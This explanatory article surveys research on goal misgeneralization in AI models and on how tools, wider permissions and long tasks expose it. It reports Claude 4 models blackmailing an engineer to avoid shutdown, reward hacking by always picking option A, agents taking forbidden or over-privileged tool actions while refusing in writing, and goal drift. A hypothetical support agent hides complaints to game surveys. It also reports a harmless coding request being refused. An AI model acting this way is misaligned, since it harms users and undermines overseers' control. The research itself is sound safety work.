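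The clearest case is Tülu 3, a model from the research institute Ai2, which has published all of the model's training data. One dataset, with about 11,000 prompts, taught the model to push back against users and reject false premises. In roughly 250 of the prompts, the user asked when someone invented a thing they had not invented, such as when James Watt invented the airplane. Tülu 3 learned to reject these questions, but it also rejected similar questions with true premises. For example, it denied that Benjamin Franklin had invented the lightning rod when a user asked when he did so.

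Murray and colleagues then trained versions of the model on different mixtures of data. The model rejected fewer true facts when they removed some of the false-invention questions or added questions about real inventions with correct answers. All of these versions still rejected over 90 percent of the false claims, so the correction did not noticeably damage the behavior the data were meant to teach. Because changing the data changed how often the model failed, this is stronger evidence than a correlation that the data caused the failure.

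Another chunk affected the model's accuracy in math. In one math dataset, 23 percent of the prompts used LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, compared with 0.07 percent in the other math sets. About two thirds of the responses in that dataset used sympy, a programming library for algebra. Tülu 3 has no access to sympy when it answers users, so it sometimes makes up the library's output. Adding LaTeX to ordinary math problems without changing their meaning made the model use sympy 50 percent more often and get fewer answers right. The effect persisted after a later stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded correct math answers.

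Making the model bigger did not solve the problem either. Ai2 trained versions of Tülu 3 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters on the same examples. The smallest followed the accidental patterns most consistently, but all three had learned them.

Commercial models behave in similar ways. Murray and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from 2025, whether 5 + 8 = 13. It replied that this was incorrect and the correct answer was 5 + 8 = 13. Its answers depended heavily on the exact wording. It answered no to "Is it correct that 2+5=7?" in all 20 attempts, but never did so in 20 attempts with "Is it true that 2+5=7?" A larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused a harmless request for code because the function names mentioned invoices and vouchers.

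The researchers found such failures with an automated search, which generates prompts, keeps the ones that produce the worst responses and recombines their features. It found misplaced behavior in models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Because the search was designed to find failures, it does not measure how often ordinary users encounter them. The companies have not released their training data, so outsiders cannot trace a particular failure to its source as Murray and colleagues did for Tülu 3.

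Most of these cases look like habits. Haiku had the correct sum, and it's hard to think of a goal that the contradiction would serve. Tülu 3 rejected fewer true facts when Murray and colleagues put other conversations before an invention question, even if those conversations showed the model rejecting claims. A model with a general goal of contradicting users should not have become more agreeable when given those examples. Tülu 3 seems to have learned a narrower behavior, tied to short questions with no earlier conversation.

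### When the answer is always A

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) report a closer counterpart to CoinRun in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*. They turned school-level math problems into multiple-choice questions and used reinforcement learning to train language models on 1,266 of them. During training, the correct answer was always option A, so a model could earn full reward either by solving the problem or by choosing A. In the test questions, the correct answer's position was random.

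Many of the smaller models learned to choose A. Qwen2.5 1.5B, from Alibaba, chose it 99 percent of the time and got 26 percent of the test questions right, about the same as guessing. A copy trained on the same questions with the options shuffled got 67 percent right. The larger Qwen models mostly kept solving the problems, although choosing A would have earned them the same reward. Size cannot be the whole explanation, because Llama 3.1 8B, from Meta, fell from 82 percent to 31 percent while the similarly sized Qwen model kept most of its accuracy.

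Some models reasoned to the correct number and then chose A anyway. Comparing the last number in the reasoning with the correct answer showed this in 19 percent of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's responses. The figure was 66 percent when another language model judged whether the reasoning supported the right answer. Both rates were far higher than those for the copy trained on shuffled options.

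The order of training may have contributed to this split. Mishra and colleagues had the models give only a letter in the first stage, the letter before the reasoning in the second, and the reasoning first only in the last. By then the models had earned a lot of reward for choosing A without working anything out, and the reward never required the answer to follow from the reasoning.

The failure looks like a habit of choosing option A rather than a loss of mathematical skill, at least in the models that still reasoned correctly. The habit also spread well beyond mathematics. On a small set of questions about subjects such as biology and management, Qwen2.5 1.5B chose A 77 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for the copy trained on shuffled options. The researchers also gave it a choice between a harmful action and honest work. It chose the harmful action in 84 percent of attempts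 when that was option A, and never when it was option B. Anyone who saw only the first version might have concluded that the model preferred harmful actions.

After further training on shuffled options, some models went back to solving the math problems. But two of the three retrained copies of Qwen2.5 1.5B still chose A on about 84 percent of the questions from other subjects, so retraining removed the reliance on the cue less reliably outside math.

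### Chess with exploding pieces

In the examples so far, the models had to work out from their training what the developers wanted. In *Unpropagated Refutation in Atomic Chess*, Co and Konuganti instead told the models the new rules. In atomic chess, capturing a piece also blows up the pieces around it. The board, the pieces and the notation are the same as in ordinary chess, so a move that looks excellent may be disastrous.

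Researchers collected 200 positions in which the best move in ordinary chess is a severe blunder in atomic chess, and gave them to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The system prompt, which contains a model's standing instructions, stated the atomic rule in full. The researchers measured how much each move reduced the player's chance of winning. The average reduction was 2.1 to 4.6 times as large under atomic rules as under ordinary rules in the same positions.

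Sometimes a model worked out that a move would be bad under the rules of atomic chess and then played it. Co and Konuganti report in *Probing Policy-Level Memorization in Reasoning LLMs via Atomic Chess* that asking for more reasoning reduced the losses, but not to the level of ordinary chess. Performance collapsed when they stopped stating the rule. The models were therefore using the rule to some extent, but did not always apply it to their final choice of move.

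The size of the gap does not show how often models ignore unusual rules in everyday work. Co and Konuganti, in *Atomic Chess as a Counterfactual Benchmark for Quantifying Rule-Conditioned Generalization*, describe the positions as worst cases, chosen because ordinary chess knowledge gives the wrong answer there. By design, a player who ignored the new rule would do well under standard rules and terribly under atomic rules. In positions not selected this way, the difference was hidden.

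The models do not seem to have had the wrong goal here, because they were presumably trying to win in both versions. Habit explains why they returned to a move they had just rejected. But atomic chess is also much rarer than ordinary chess, so even a player with no misleading habits might find it harder. Co and Konuganti describe the result as memorization in one paper and, in *Atomic Chess Reveals Compositional Reasoning Failures in LLMs*, as a failure to combine a new rule with the rest of the game, and both descriptions fit the data.

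*Just Do It!?* (2025) reports a similar gap between reasoning and action in agents that operate a computer for a user. One user asked for a 20,000-gigabyte partition on a disk that could hold 54 gigabytes. The agent noted that this was unsafe and unrealistic, but justified going ahead by saying the user had asked for it. Prompting agents to reflect made some of them describe the harm more explicitly before they carried on. A proxy goal is a more natural explanation here than in the chess games, because "do what the user asked" would account for the same choice across many different tasks.

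### The ruler in the photograph

The best-known objection to this is that a wrong goal often looks just like incompetence. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* gives the example of a classifier that learned to recognize skin cancer from photographs. Its developers noticed that it was more likely to call a lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the picture, presumably because doctors tend to measure the lesions that worry them. Shah and colleagues say the classifier competently pursued the goal of detecting rulers, but one could also say it was bad at detecting cancer.

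Their definition doesn't settle the matter without another experiment, because the answer depends on how much tuning the classifier would need. If the classifier had learned what malignant lesions look like but gave too much weight to rulers, tuning it on a few hundred photographs without rulers might correct it. If it had learned little about lesions, it would have to learn the task almost from scratch, so by this definition it would lack the skill.

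The review also complains that all the examples it found came from demonstrations, some with very crude differences between training and testing, and that none had caused harm in the real world. Its other complaint is that researchers could observe only what a system did, so they couldn't establish that it had learned a goal at all. Victoria Krakovna, one of Shah's co-authors, made a similar point in an interview that the review quotes: "Maybe it's just following the wrong heuristic or something." The flight-booking assistant is an exception, because its goal consists of three numbers that anyone can read.

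The objection is strong for the ruler classifier and fairly strong for the tree-chopping agent, but much weaker where researchers measured the skill separately. The CoinRun agent got past its obstacles, and so did the agent that followed a misleading partner between colored spheres. In the mazes of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, the agents that misgeneralized kept scoring well on the proxy, whereas an agent that lacked the skill would have scored badly on both goals.

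The complaint about demonstrations has also weakened since the review appeared in 2023. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 were commercial products, and they failed without a specially built environment. But these newer cases bring back the doubt about goals. The language models often had the relevant knowledge and sometimes wrote down the right answer, yet their errors followed a phrase or the position of an option more closely than any goal. The best evidence for something like a goal still comes from small agents in simple games.

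The review suggests that a capable system that behaves as if it had the wrong goal is misaligned in practice, whatever is going on inside it. That seems right for the immediate damage, since a refused request is just as useless if it came from a habit. Whether the model has a habit or a proxy goal matters more for predicting what it will do next. A habit should not appear when its cue is absent, as when a small change of wording made Haiku accept a sum. A model with a proxy goal may find another way to reach it, and more tools will give it more ways to do so.

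## New tools and powers to act

A new tool can change what a model does without changing its goal. The model takes whichever available action best serves its goal, so an action that the tool makes possible changes the model's choice only if it serves the goal better than every action available in training. Two goals can therefore lead to the same action in training and to different actions once the tool is available.

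### A support assistant that can issue refunds

Suppose a company trains a model to answer customer complaints. The developers want it to settle each claim correctly, but it has learned to make customers sound satisfied. In training it can only explain the refund policy in wording the company has approved, so it cannot please anyone with a false promise. After release, the company lets it issue refunds.

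A customer then asks for a refund on a jacket that the policy does not cover. The scores below are invented and run from 0 to 10.

| Action | How satisfied the customer sounds | How correctly the model settles the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the policy curtly | 2 | 7 |
| Explain the policy patiently | 5 | 10 |
| Refund the jacket | 9 | 0 |

When the model can only explain, a patient explanation best serves both the proxy goal and the intended goal. Once it can also issue refunds, a refund best serves the proxy goal but is the worst option for the intended goal.

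Only some claims become distinguishing situations when the model has the refund tool. If the policy covers the jacket, a refund is the best action under both goals, so a company that tried the tool only on valid claims would see happy customers and correct payments. A rise in refunds would not be evidence of a problem either, since some refunds that the model could not issue before are also correct under the intended goal. To tell the goals apart, testers would need claims that are invalid, or valid for less than the customer is asking.

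A model that has only a habit of explaining the policy patiently would probably not use the refund tool, but one that pursues the proxy would use it if it realized that a refund would please the customer. A small game agent would have to discover this by trial and error, but a language model can work it out from the tool's description.

In this example, the tool was absent from training. The company could instead widen the permissions on a tool the model already knows, or give tools to a model that learned restraint only in conversation. These changes can go wrong for different reasons.

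### Wider permissions on a familiar tool

Suppose the support model could issue refunds in training, but only up to $20. It would have learned how to use the tool, but not that a $2,000 refund needs more care than a $20 one, because the software blocked any refund over $20. If the company then raises the cap, the model will still know how to issue refunds, but the $20 limit will no longer block its larger mistakes.

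Some agents use more power than a task needs. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tested eleven models on tasks where a limited tool was enough but a more powerful one was also available. Most used the more powerful tool at least some of the time, although the rate was below 10 percent for Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. When a tool failed, many agents quickly switched to a broader one.

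*FORTIS* (2026) documents the same tendency under ordinary conditions, with no adversary, and describes three patterns behind it. Models preferred tools that required fewer arguments (the details a caller has to fill in), even when they had the details the other tools required. They chose a tool that acts on many resources at once when they could have used a narrower tool several times. They also treated a missing optional feature in the narrower tool as permission to use a more powerful one.

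Moving to another tool after a failure suggests a goal of finishing the task, while the preference for fewer arguments looks more like a habit.

Agents may also choose over-privileged tools partly because they don't know how much privilege each tool carries. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) gave agents this information. Over-privileged choices fell by up to 19.3 percentage points, and irrelevant information in the same format did not have this effect. But on most models the information mainly delayed the use of powerful tools until the agent had tried the standard ones, which suggests that ignorance is not the whole explanation. Combining the information with an instruction worked better. In the best configuration, the share of scenarios that agents completed without a risky tool rose from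 18.8 to 51.1 percent.

These experiments gave models a choice between tools, which is not quite the same as raising the limit on a tool they trained with. The results make it plausible that a model would take advantage of a higher limit, but they don't measure how often it would.

### Restraint that is tied to words

Developers teach models restraint largely by rewarding written refusals. A model trained this way could learn to avoid causing harm, or it could learn to write a refusal when a request sounds harmful. Both lead to the same reply in a plain chat, where the model can only produce text. Once given tools, a model that learned only to write refusals can refuse a request in writing and still carry it out.

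Early evidence came from agents that operate a web browser. In *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents* (2024), Kumar, Lau and colleagues wrote 100 harmful requests in two forms. The chat version might ask for a fraudulent email, while the browser version would ask the agent to write and send one. Most of the websites were imitations that the researchers ran. The study appeared at a conference in 2025 as *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents*.

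When the researchers did not disguise the requests, GPT-4o attempted 12 percent of them as a chatbot and 74 percent as a browser agent. The increase was much smaller for other models, and agents built on Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 attempted only 11 and 10 percent.

Browser agents read much more text than chatbots usually do, but length alone does not explain the gap for models other than Gemini 1.5. When Kumar and colleagues put a Wikipedia page of about 25,000 tokens (short units of text) before each chat request, only Gemini 1.5 became noticeably more compliant.

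In some logs, the agent wrote that it could not help and then continued the task. The researchers suggest that refusal training consisted mostly of short exchanges and included few browser tasks. They also suggest that models may have learned to produce refusals because refusals earned reward, without learning to stop the task. Producing refusals would then be a proxy goal, although a habit of apologizing would explain the logs equally well.

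In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) measured how often models refuse a request in writing while also attempting the forbidden action. In February 2026 they gave six models simulated tools in six fields: pharmaceuticals, finance, education, human resources, law and computer infrastructure. The test requests were for things the model's role did not permit, such as individual patients' records. The researchers recorded whether the model attempted any forbidden tool call and, separately, whether its final reply was a refusal. The table gives results for an ordinary system prompt with no special safety advice.

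| Model | Runs with no forbidden call | Same, counting only runs with a tool call | Written refusal plus a forbidden call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 24% | 2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 11% | 21% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 15% | 4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 14% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 14% | 8% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 11% | 7% |

Sonnet did best mainly because it made no tool call in 74 percent of runs, compared with 7 percent for DeepSeek. Cartagena and Teixeira treat this as tool avoidance more than good judgment, and the middle column supports that reading. But that column is somewhat unfair to Sonnet, since making no call is often the right response to a forbidden request.

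The share of runs with no forbidden call also varied by field. Averaged across the models, it was 20 percent in education, 21 percent in infrastructure, 33 percent in both pharmaceuticals and finance, 54 percent in law and 56 percent in human resources.

A system prompt that told the model to check whether each action was authorized helped all six models, raising this share to between 38 and 95 percent. But in 219 runs, the model refused in writing and still attempted a forbidden call. A prompt that encouraged tool use made every model except DeepSeek worse. With that prompt, GPT-5.2 attempted a forbidden call in 79 percent of the runs in which it refused in writing, compared with 7 percent for Sonnet.

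A written refusal after a forbidden call may still reflect restraint, since the model may have opened the records, recognized the problem and then withheld them. In a real system, though, it would already have accessed the data. In one run, Sonnet recognized the request as an attempt at manipulation but still tried to read four secret credentials, reasoning that the tools had their own access controls. This looks more like a wrong assumption about its environment than a sign that its restraint applies only to what it writes. For most of the models, the most common failure was making the forbidden call without refusing at all.

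To test whether refusals in chat carry over to tool use, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, gave five open-weight models the same harmful requests in chat and with tools. Of the requests each model refused in chat, between 10 percent (Command R 7B) and 52 percent (Qwen3 14B) led to an unsafe call when the model had tools. Command R's low figure is weak evidence of safety, because the model called a tool on only 11 percent of harmful requests and every one of those calls was unsafe.

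The researchers also identified a pattern of internal activity associated with refusal. This signal was weaker in four of the five models when the prompt included tools, and in all five a weaker signal predicted an unsafe call. Restoring the signal to its level in chat removed 90 percent of unsafe calls in Gemma 3 27B but only 13 to 34 percent in the other models, mostly by stopping the model from calling any tool. The weaker signal is therefore at best a partial explanation. The prompts with tools were also worded differently from the chat prompts, which could account for some of the gap.

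Restraint learned in text can sometimes carry over to actions. *Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) studied seven open-weight models that could call a tool to fetch a web page. Before training, 34 percent of the models' calls for harmful requests came with a written refusal. The researchers then trained each model on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 harmless requests with ordinary answers, none of which involved a tool. In three models, the rate of calls for harmful requests fell by 20, 55 and 62 percentage points, while the same models still used the tool for about 95 percent or more of harmless requests. The drop suggests that these three models learned more than how to write refusals.

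The other four models either also called the tool less for harmless requests or stopped using it properly, so their results provide little evidence about restraint. Nawal and colleagues also found that withholding a tool call does not always prevent harm. Mistral 7B fetched the page for only 8 percent of harmful requests but gave a harmful answer to 67 percent of them, mostly drawing on its training.

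### Anthropic's account of Claude 4

Anthropic has published the most detailed account of how one company's safety training failed to cover tool use. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, investigated why Claude 4 models misbehaved in fictional dilemmas in which they acted as agents, sometimes blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They considered three hypotheses:

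- The training meant to make the model helpful, honest and harmless had accidentally rewarded such behavior.
- The behavior had generalized from other parts of training, such as those meant to improve the model's abilities.
- Safety training had gaps, and in those gaps the model went back to what it had learned in pre-training.

They concluded that the third was largely responsible. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, the vast majority of its alignment data was ordinary chat without tool use. This had been enough for models that people used mostly for chatting.

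Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter page on the same research, describes an experiment that ran a scaled-down version of post-training, focused on alignment data, on a smaller, Haiku-sized model. The rate of misbehavior fell only slightly and leveled off early. If the alignment data had been rewarding the misbehavior, the rate should have risen.

The researchers then tried other training data. The first four rows below show Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misbehavior across three tests: blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime. The last row covers only the blackmail test and uses a different starting model.

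| Added training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well (30 million tokens) | 22% | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with responses that also discuss ethics | 22% | 3% |
| A larger set of these (85 million tokens) | 22% | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves (3 million tokens) | 22% | about 1% |
| Documents about Claude's constitution, and stories about well-behaved AIs | 65% | 19% |

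The first row is surprising because every example showed an AI resisting a temptation much like those in the tests, yet the rate barely fell. Examples that also included good reasons worked far better. The advice data, in which the user faced the dilemma and the model only talked about it, worked as well as the largest set of matching dilemmas while using about one twenty-eighth of the text. The most important step in producing the advice was having Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should think and behave. Without that step, the rate was 19 percent.

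These results complicate the explanation that the misbehavior arose because the training data lacked tools. The advice data consisted entirely of chat, yet training on it nearly eliminated misbehavior by agents with tools. Claude 4's earlier chat data must therefore have lacked something else, perhaps hard ethical choices or good reasons for making them.

In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues took reinforcement-learning tasks built around harmful chat requests, added descriptions of tools irrelevant to the requests, and made the system prompts more varied. They left the users' messages unchanged. Test scores then improved faster, by a small but significant amount. This suggests that the model had partly tied its restraint to prompts that look like plain chat, much as Tülu 3 tied a way of solving problems to LaTeX. However, the researchers changed the tools and the system prompts together,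 so either could be responsible.

Some models that did well on the tests still misbehaved in other situations. Training on dilemmas similar to the tests lowered the rate of misbehavior on them but did not improve the model's results on a broader automated assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had such training and almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test, but a later Anthropic post describes other failures by agents, such as altering records and hiding a code change.

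### Falling back on pre-training or pursuing a proxy

In the refund example, the support model learned a proxy in training, and the new tool gave it a better way to pursue that proxy. Kutasov and colleagues describe a different failure. According to Anthropic, Claude 4 had learned too little about how to behave as an agent in a dilemma, so it treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as an AI in such a story might.

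Two results directly support this account. Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as one would expect if its safety training were tied to the Claude character. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs also reduced misbehavior, even though the stories did not target blackmail or the other situations tested.

The evidence against the second hypothesis is weaker. Kutasov and colleagues point out that alignment kept improving during reinforcement learning, but the runs they describe used tasks aimed at harmlessness. A model could still learn from other tasks, such as coding, to finish the job by any means. A successful remedy doesn't identify the cause either, because better data might either fill a gap or correct a learned proxy.

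Measuring the behavior at successive stages of training would help separate the two explanations. If the model is falling back on pre-training, the behavior should be present before post-training begins and change little afterwards. If it has learned a proxy, the behavior should become more common as training rewards the proxy. The scaled-down run fits the first pattern, but it would have to include the rest of post-training to be a fair test of the second. Developers could also retrain the model without the suspected reward. A proxy that depended on that reward should then disappear, while behavior from pre-training should remain.

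Another approach is to change what the new action achieves. Suppose the company pays refunds as store credit, which annoys customers, and the model can see this in their replies. A model whose goal is satisfied-sounding customers should then issue fewer refunds for invalid claims, while one imitating support agents from its pre-training text should change less. Changing the assistant's name or making the scenario read less like fiction should affect the imitating model more.

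If changing the pre-training data reduced misbehavior, that would not prove that pre-training caused it. In Barzdukas and colleagues' model, when two policies earn equal reward, reinforcement learning selects the one that was more common at the start. Stories about well-behaved AIs could therefore reduce misbehavior by changing which policy is selected, even if the misbehavior came from a proxy. Both causes could also act together, with reward strengthening a tendency that came from pre-training.

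The two failures need different remedies. Anthropic's results suggest that developers can fill a gap in safety training with data quite unlike the situation where the model failed. Such data probably wouldn't remove a proxy that training still rewards. Kutasov and colleagues do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to exploit flawed rewards if its training tasks encourage it to do so. The support company would have to train its model on invalid claims, with the refund tool available, and give a higher reward for rejecting them.

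## Longer tasks and conversations

A model may behave differently when it has longer to work, even if its tools and permissions stay the same. The *horizon* of a task is how long the model works on it, in steps or time. A step is one action and its result, such as running a command and reading the output.

A longer task or conversation gives a model more chances to take a rare unwanted action, and it can weaken the effect of instructions given at the start. It also lets the model reach some outcomes that take many steps and continue after an obstacle that would have ended a shorter training episode. A model with no proxy goal can still take a rare bad action or lose track of its instructions, so an incident late in a long run is weak evidence about what the model was pursuing.

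### How fast tasks are getting longer

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's *time horizon* as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the model is predicted to complete with a 50 percent chance of success. METR, a research organization that tests AI models, pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and records how long they take. It then fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time and finds where the curve crosses 50 percent. The time horizon measures how difficult a task the model can manage, not how long the model runs. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions.

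*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, most of them in software. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. It now doubles about every 3.6 months, which would multiply it by ten in a year. METR had found a doubling time of seven months for models released between 2019 and early 2025, which would only triple it in a year.

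Models are also improving on real work, but from a lower level. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, estimates agents' success rates on the company's own research. From March to October, they rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. Those rates are well below what a 27-hour time horizon would suggest. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and agents do worse on messier tasks.

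### More chances for a rare action

Suppose that at each step a model has a 0.01 percent chance of taking some unwanted action, such as deleting the wrong file, and that the steps are independent. If p is that chance, the model gets through one step safely with probability 1 − p, and through n steps with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one unwanted action is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

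With p = 0.0001, this gives:

| Steps | Chance of at least one unwanted action | Average number of unwanted actions |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.2% | 0.002 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 50,000 | 99.3% | 5 |

In this calculation, the model is as likely to make a mistake at step 10,000 as at step 1. Its goals and habits have not changed, but a longer task gives it more opportunities to go wrong.

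Short tests can easily miss such a rate. A developer who runs 100 tests of 20 steps each has an 82 percent chance of seeing no unwanted action. METR does not report the task length at which models succeed 99 percent of the time, because measuring it would take many more tasks. A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 is far harder to measure than one of 1 in 100.

In a long run, the model may build on a mistake for thousands of steps. Splitting the work into short tasks lets a person check the results between tasks, but it would not reduce the average number of unwanted actions. If the model takes an average of one unwanted action per 10,000 steps, 500 tasks of 20 steps would produce as many on average as a single run of 10,000 steps.

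Real steps are not independent, partly because failures tend to cluster by task. METR found that an agent built on GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If unwanted actions cluster in the same way, the formula overestimates how many long runs will contain one.

For example, suppose a model takes no unwanted actions on 99 percent of tasks, but takes one at 1 percent of steps on the rest. The average rate is 0.01 percent per step. In runs of 10,000 steps, about 1 percent of runs contain an unwanted action, and each of those contains about 100. If every step instead had the same independent 0.01 percent risk, about 63 percent of runs would contain at least one.

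The formula instead underestimates the risk if early steps make later ones riskier. Suppose the rate of unwanted actions is 0.01 percent per step for the first 1,000 steps and 0.1 percent after that, perhaps because the model has begun to imitate its own earlier mistakes. The chance of at least one unwanted action in 10,000 steps is then over 99.9 percent, so an estimate from short runs would be too low.

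These cases are hard to tell apart in short runs. Over 20 steps, the chance of an unwanted action is 0.20 percent if steps are independent, 0.18 percent if failures cluster by task, and 0.20 percent if the rate rises later. A developer has to run some long tasks to find out which applies.

### Drifting away from the instructions

*Goal drift* is an agent's tendency to depart over time from the objective in its instructions. It differs from goal misgeneralization because the original goal comes from the prompt, not from training, and the model's weights do not change. But training can still influence what the agent drifts toward.

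In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt gave each agent a goal, such as minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. At each three-month step, the agent received new prices and bought or sold stocks. News articles and emails contained arguments for a competing goal, such as profit, but no instructions to change the agent's own goal.

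The researchers compared the share of its budget that each agent put into stocks fitting its goal, with and without this pressure. If the share fell from 80 percent to 60 percent, the drift score was 0.2. When the prompt only stated the goal, scores over 30 steps ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximize profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to minimize emissions. Telling the agents that the stated goal was their only goal, and to ignore the other one, nearly eliminated the drift.

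Agents found it harder to change course. In another experiment, they had to pursue profit temporarily and then return to cutting emissions. They drifted more when the temporary phase was longer. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still bought the right stocks after 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens, and at worst failed to sell a few of the old ones.

Arike and colleagues tested whether the agents drifted simply because their instructions were far back in the text. They replaced the temporary phase with a message of the same length that repeated a single token. Drift was much lower on nearly every measure, so distance alone does not explain it. They then restored the messages to the agent but replaced the agent's own replies with random strings. Drift increased with the number of replies, which suggests that agents partly continue patterns in their earlier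 behavior. The researchers call this evidence only suggestive, since most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

Newer models do better on the same test. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on the fund task, with an even more explicit prompt. Over 30 steps under pressure, only GPT-4o mini drifted noticeably.

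The newer models were less reliable when they inherited another model's mistakes. The researchers let GPT-4o mini run the fund for 30 steps, during which it drifted from its goal, and then had another model take over for 10 more. Qwen3 235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly continued in the wrong direction, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the goal. In a longer version with a temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 always recovered fully within 10 steps. Most of the others identified the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but did not sell the stocks they had inherited.

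Some apparent drift came from unclear instructions. GPT-5 mini also failed to recover fully when the prompt did not state that the budget included stocks the fund already held. It recovered consistently once the prompt included this detail.

In another experiment, Menon and colleagues rewrote the system prompt after 15 steps to give the opposite goal. Qwen3 235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal, although the only trace of it left was in the run's history. The version of Sonnet that reasons before acting usually switched to the new goal. Distance cannot explain the difference between the two Sonnet versions, because both had the same text in context.

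The same researchers also tried an emergency room simulation, in which the agent had to put insured patients first despite pressure to treat the sickest. They found that the effect of inherited mistakes depended heavily on the environment, so the rates from the trading simulation probably don't apply to other tasks.

### Coding agents that change sides

In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) used a more realistic setting, giving coding agents 12 programming tasks in succession and a standing instruction to favor one value over another. For example, one instruction told agents to favor efficiency over security by reusing an earlier login check instead of repeating it before sensitive operations. The code contained comments in favor of the opposing value. The researchers ran each experiment ten times with each of three models, and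 shuffled the tasks so that later ones would not be harder on average.

GPT-5 mini violated the efficiency instruction in every run by the ninth task. The rate of violations that another model judged deliberate rose from zero on the first task to 100 percent by the ninth, so a test that ended after the first task would have missed them. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 rarely violated this instruction, apart from one Grok run that violated it on every task.

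GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 often abandoned instructions that conflicted with privacy or security, but rarely abandoned instructions that protected either. Forgetting should affect both kinds of instruction, so this asymmetry suggests that values learned in training were overriding the prompt. Grok Code Fast 1, however, did drift away from privacy under pressure.

The number of hostile comments grew with the number of tasks, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effects of length and repeated persuasion. One comparison without hostile comments helps separate them. In it, GPT-5 mini and Grok Code Fast 1 increasingly ignored an instruction to write passwords directly into the code, yet the judge did not find that they had planned to ignore it. Saebo and colleagues suggest that these may be failures of ability, which would include forgetting.

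### Safeguards in long conversations

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs, and that training one of them to remember kept it aligned for longer. This is the most direct evidence that instructions lose their effect over long runs, but OpenAI did not publish the rates or the length at which the problem began. The finding also concerns agents carrying out tasks, whose instructions may include restrictions on what they can do, rather than a chatbot's trained refusals.

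Length alone seems to weaken those refusals only a little, at least up to a point. In Kumar and colleagues' tests, the long Wikipedia page weakened them noticeably in only one model, which fits the small effect of filler in the trading simulation. But a real conversation also contains the model's own earlier replies, and the trading experiments suggest that these matter more than length. If a chatbot has already given in several times, the conversation it is responding to includes those examples.

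That inference comes from agents that trade stocks, not from people who talk to a chatbot for hours or weeks. To test it, researchers would need to compare conversations of the same length, some in which the chatbot had held firm and others in which it had given way, each followed by the same harmful request. If the refusal rate fell equally in both groups, the cause would be the length of the conversation. If it fell only where the chatbot had given way, the cause would be the chatbot's own earlier behavior.

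### Outcomes that take many steps

A longer horizon can also expose a proxy goal by making new outcomes possible. For example, the game agent keeps gathering shields after the last monster is dead. Its training games were so short that monsters nearly always remained, so gathering shields was useful for the whole game. Only a longer game could continue to the point where shields were worthless.

Language-model agents can also plan toward distant outcomes. Suppose the support assistant whose proxy goal is satisfied-sounding customers now works for weeks instead of handling one conversation at a time. It might notice that the company surveys customers only when their complaints close as resolved. It could then merge angry customers' complaints into other cases so that those customers never receive the survey. In training, it already had permission to merge complaints, but a single conversation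 was too short for this to affect the survey results.

Plans of this kind become more practical as models become more reliable. If a model succeeds at each step of a 100-step plan with 99 percent probability, it completes the whole plan 37 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent per step, it completes the plan 90 percent of the time. These numbers are only illustrative, because real agents can often recover from a failed step. But a small gain in skill can make a long plan worth attempting, even if the model's goal stays the same.

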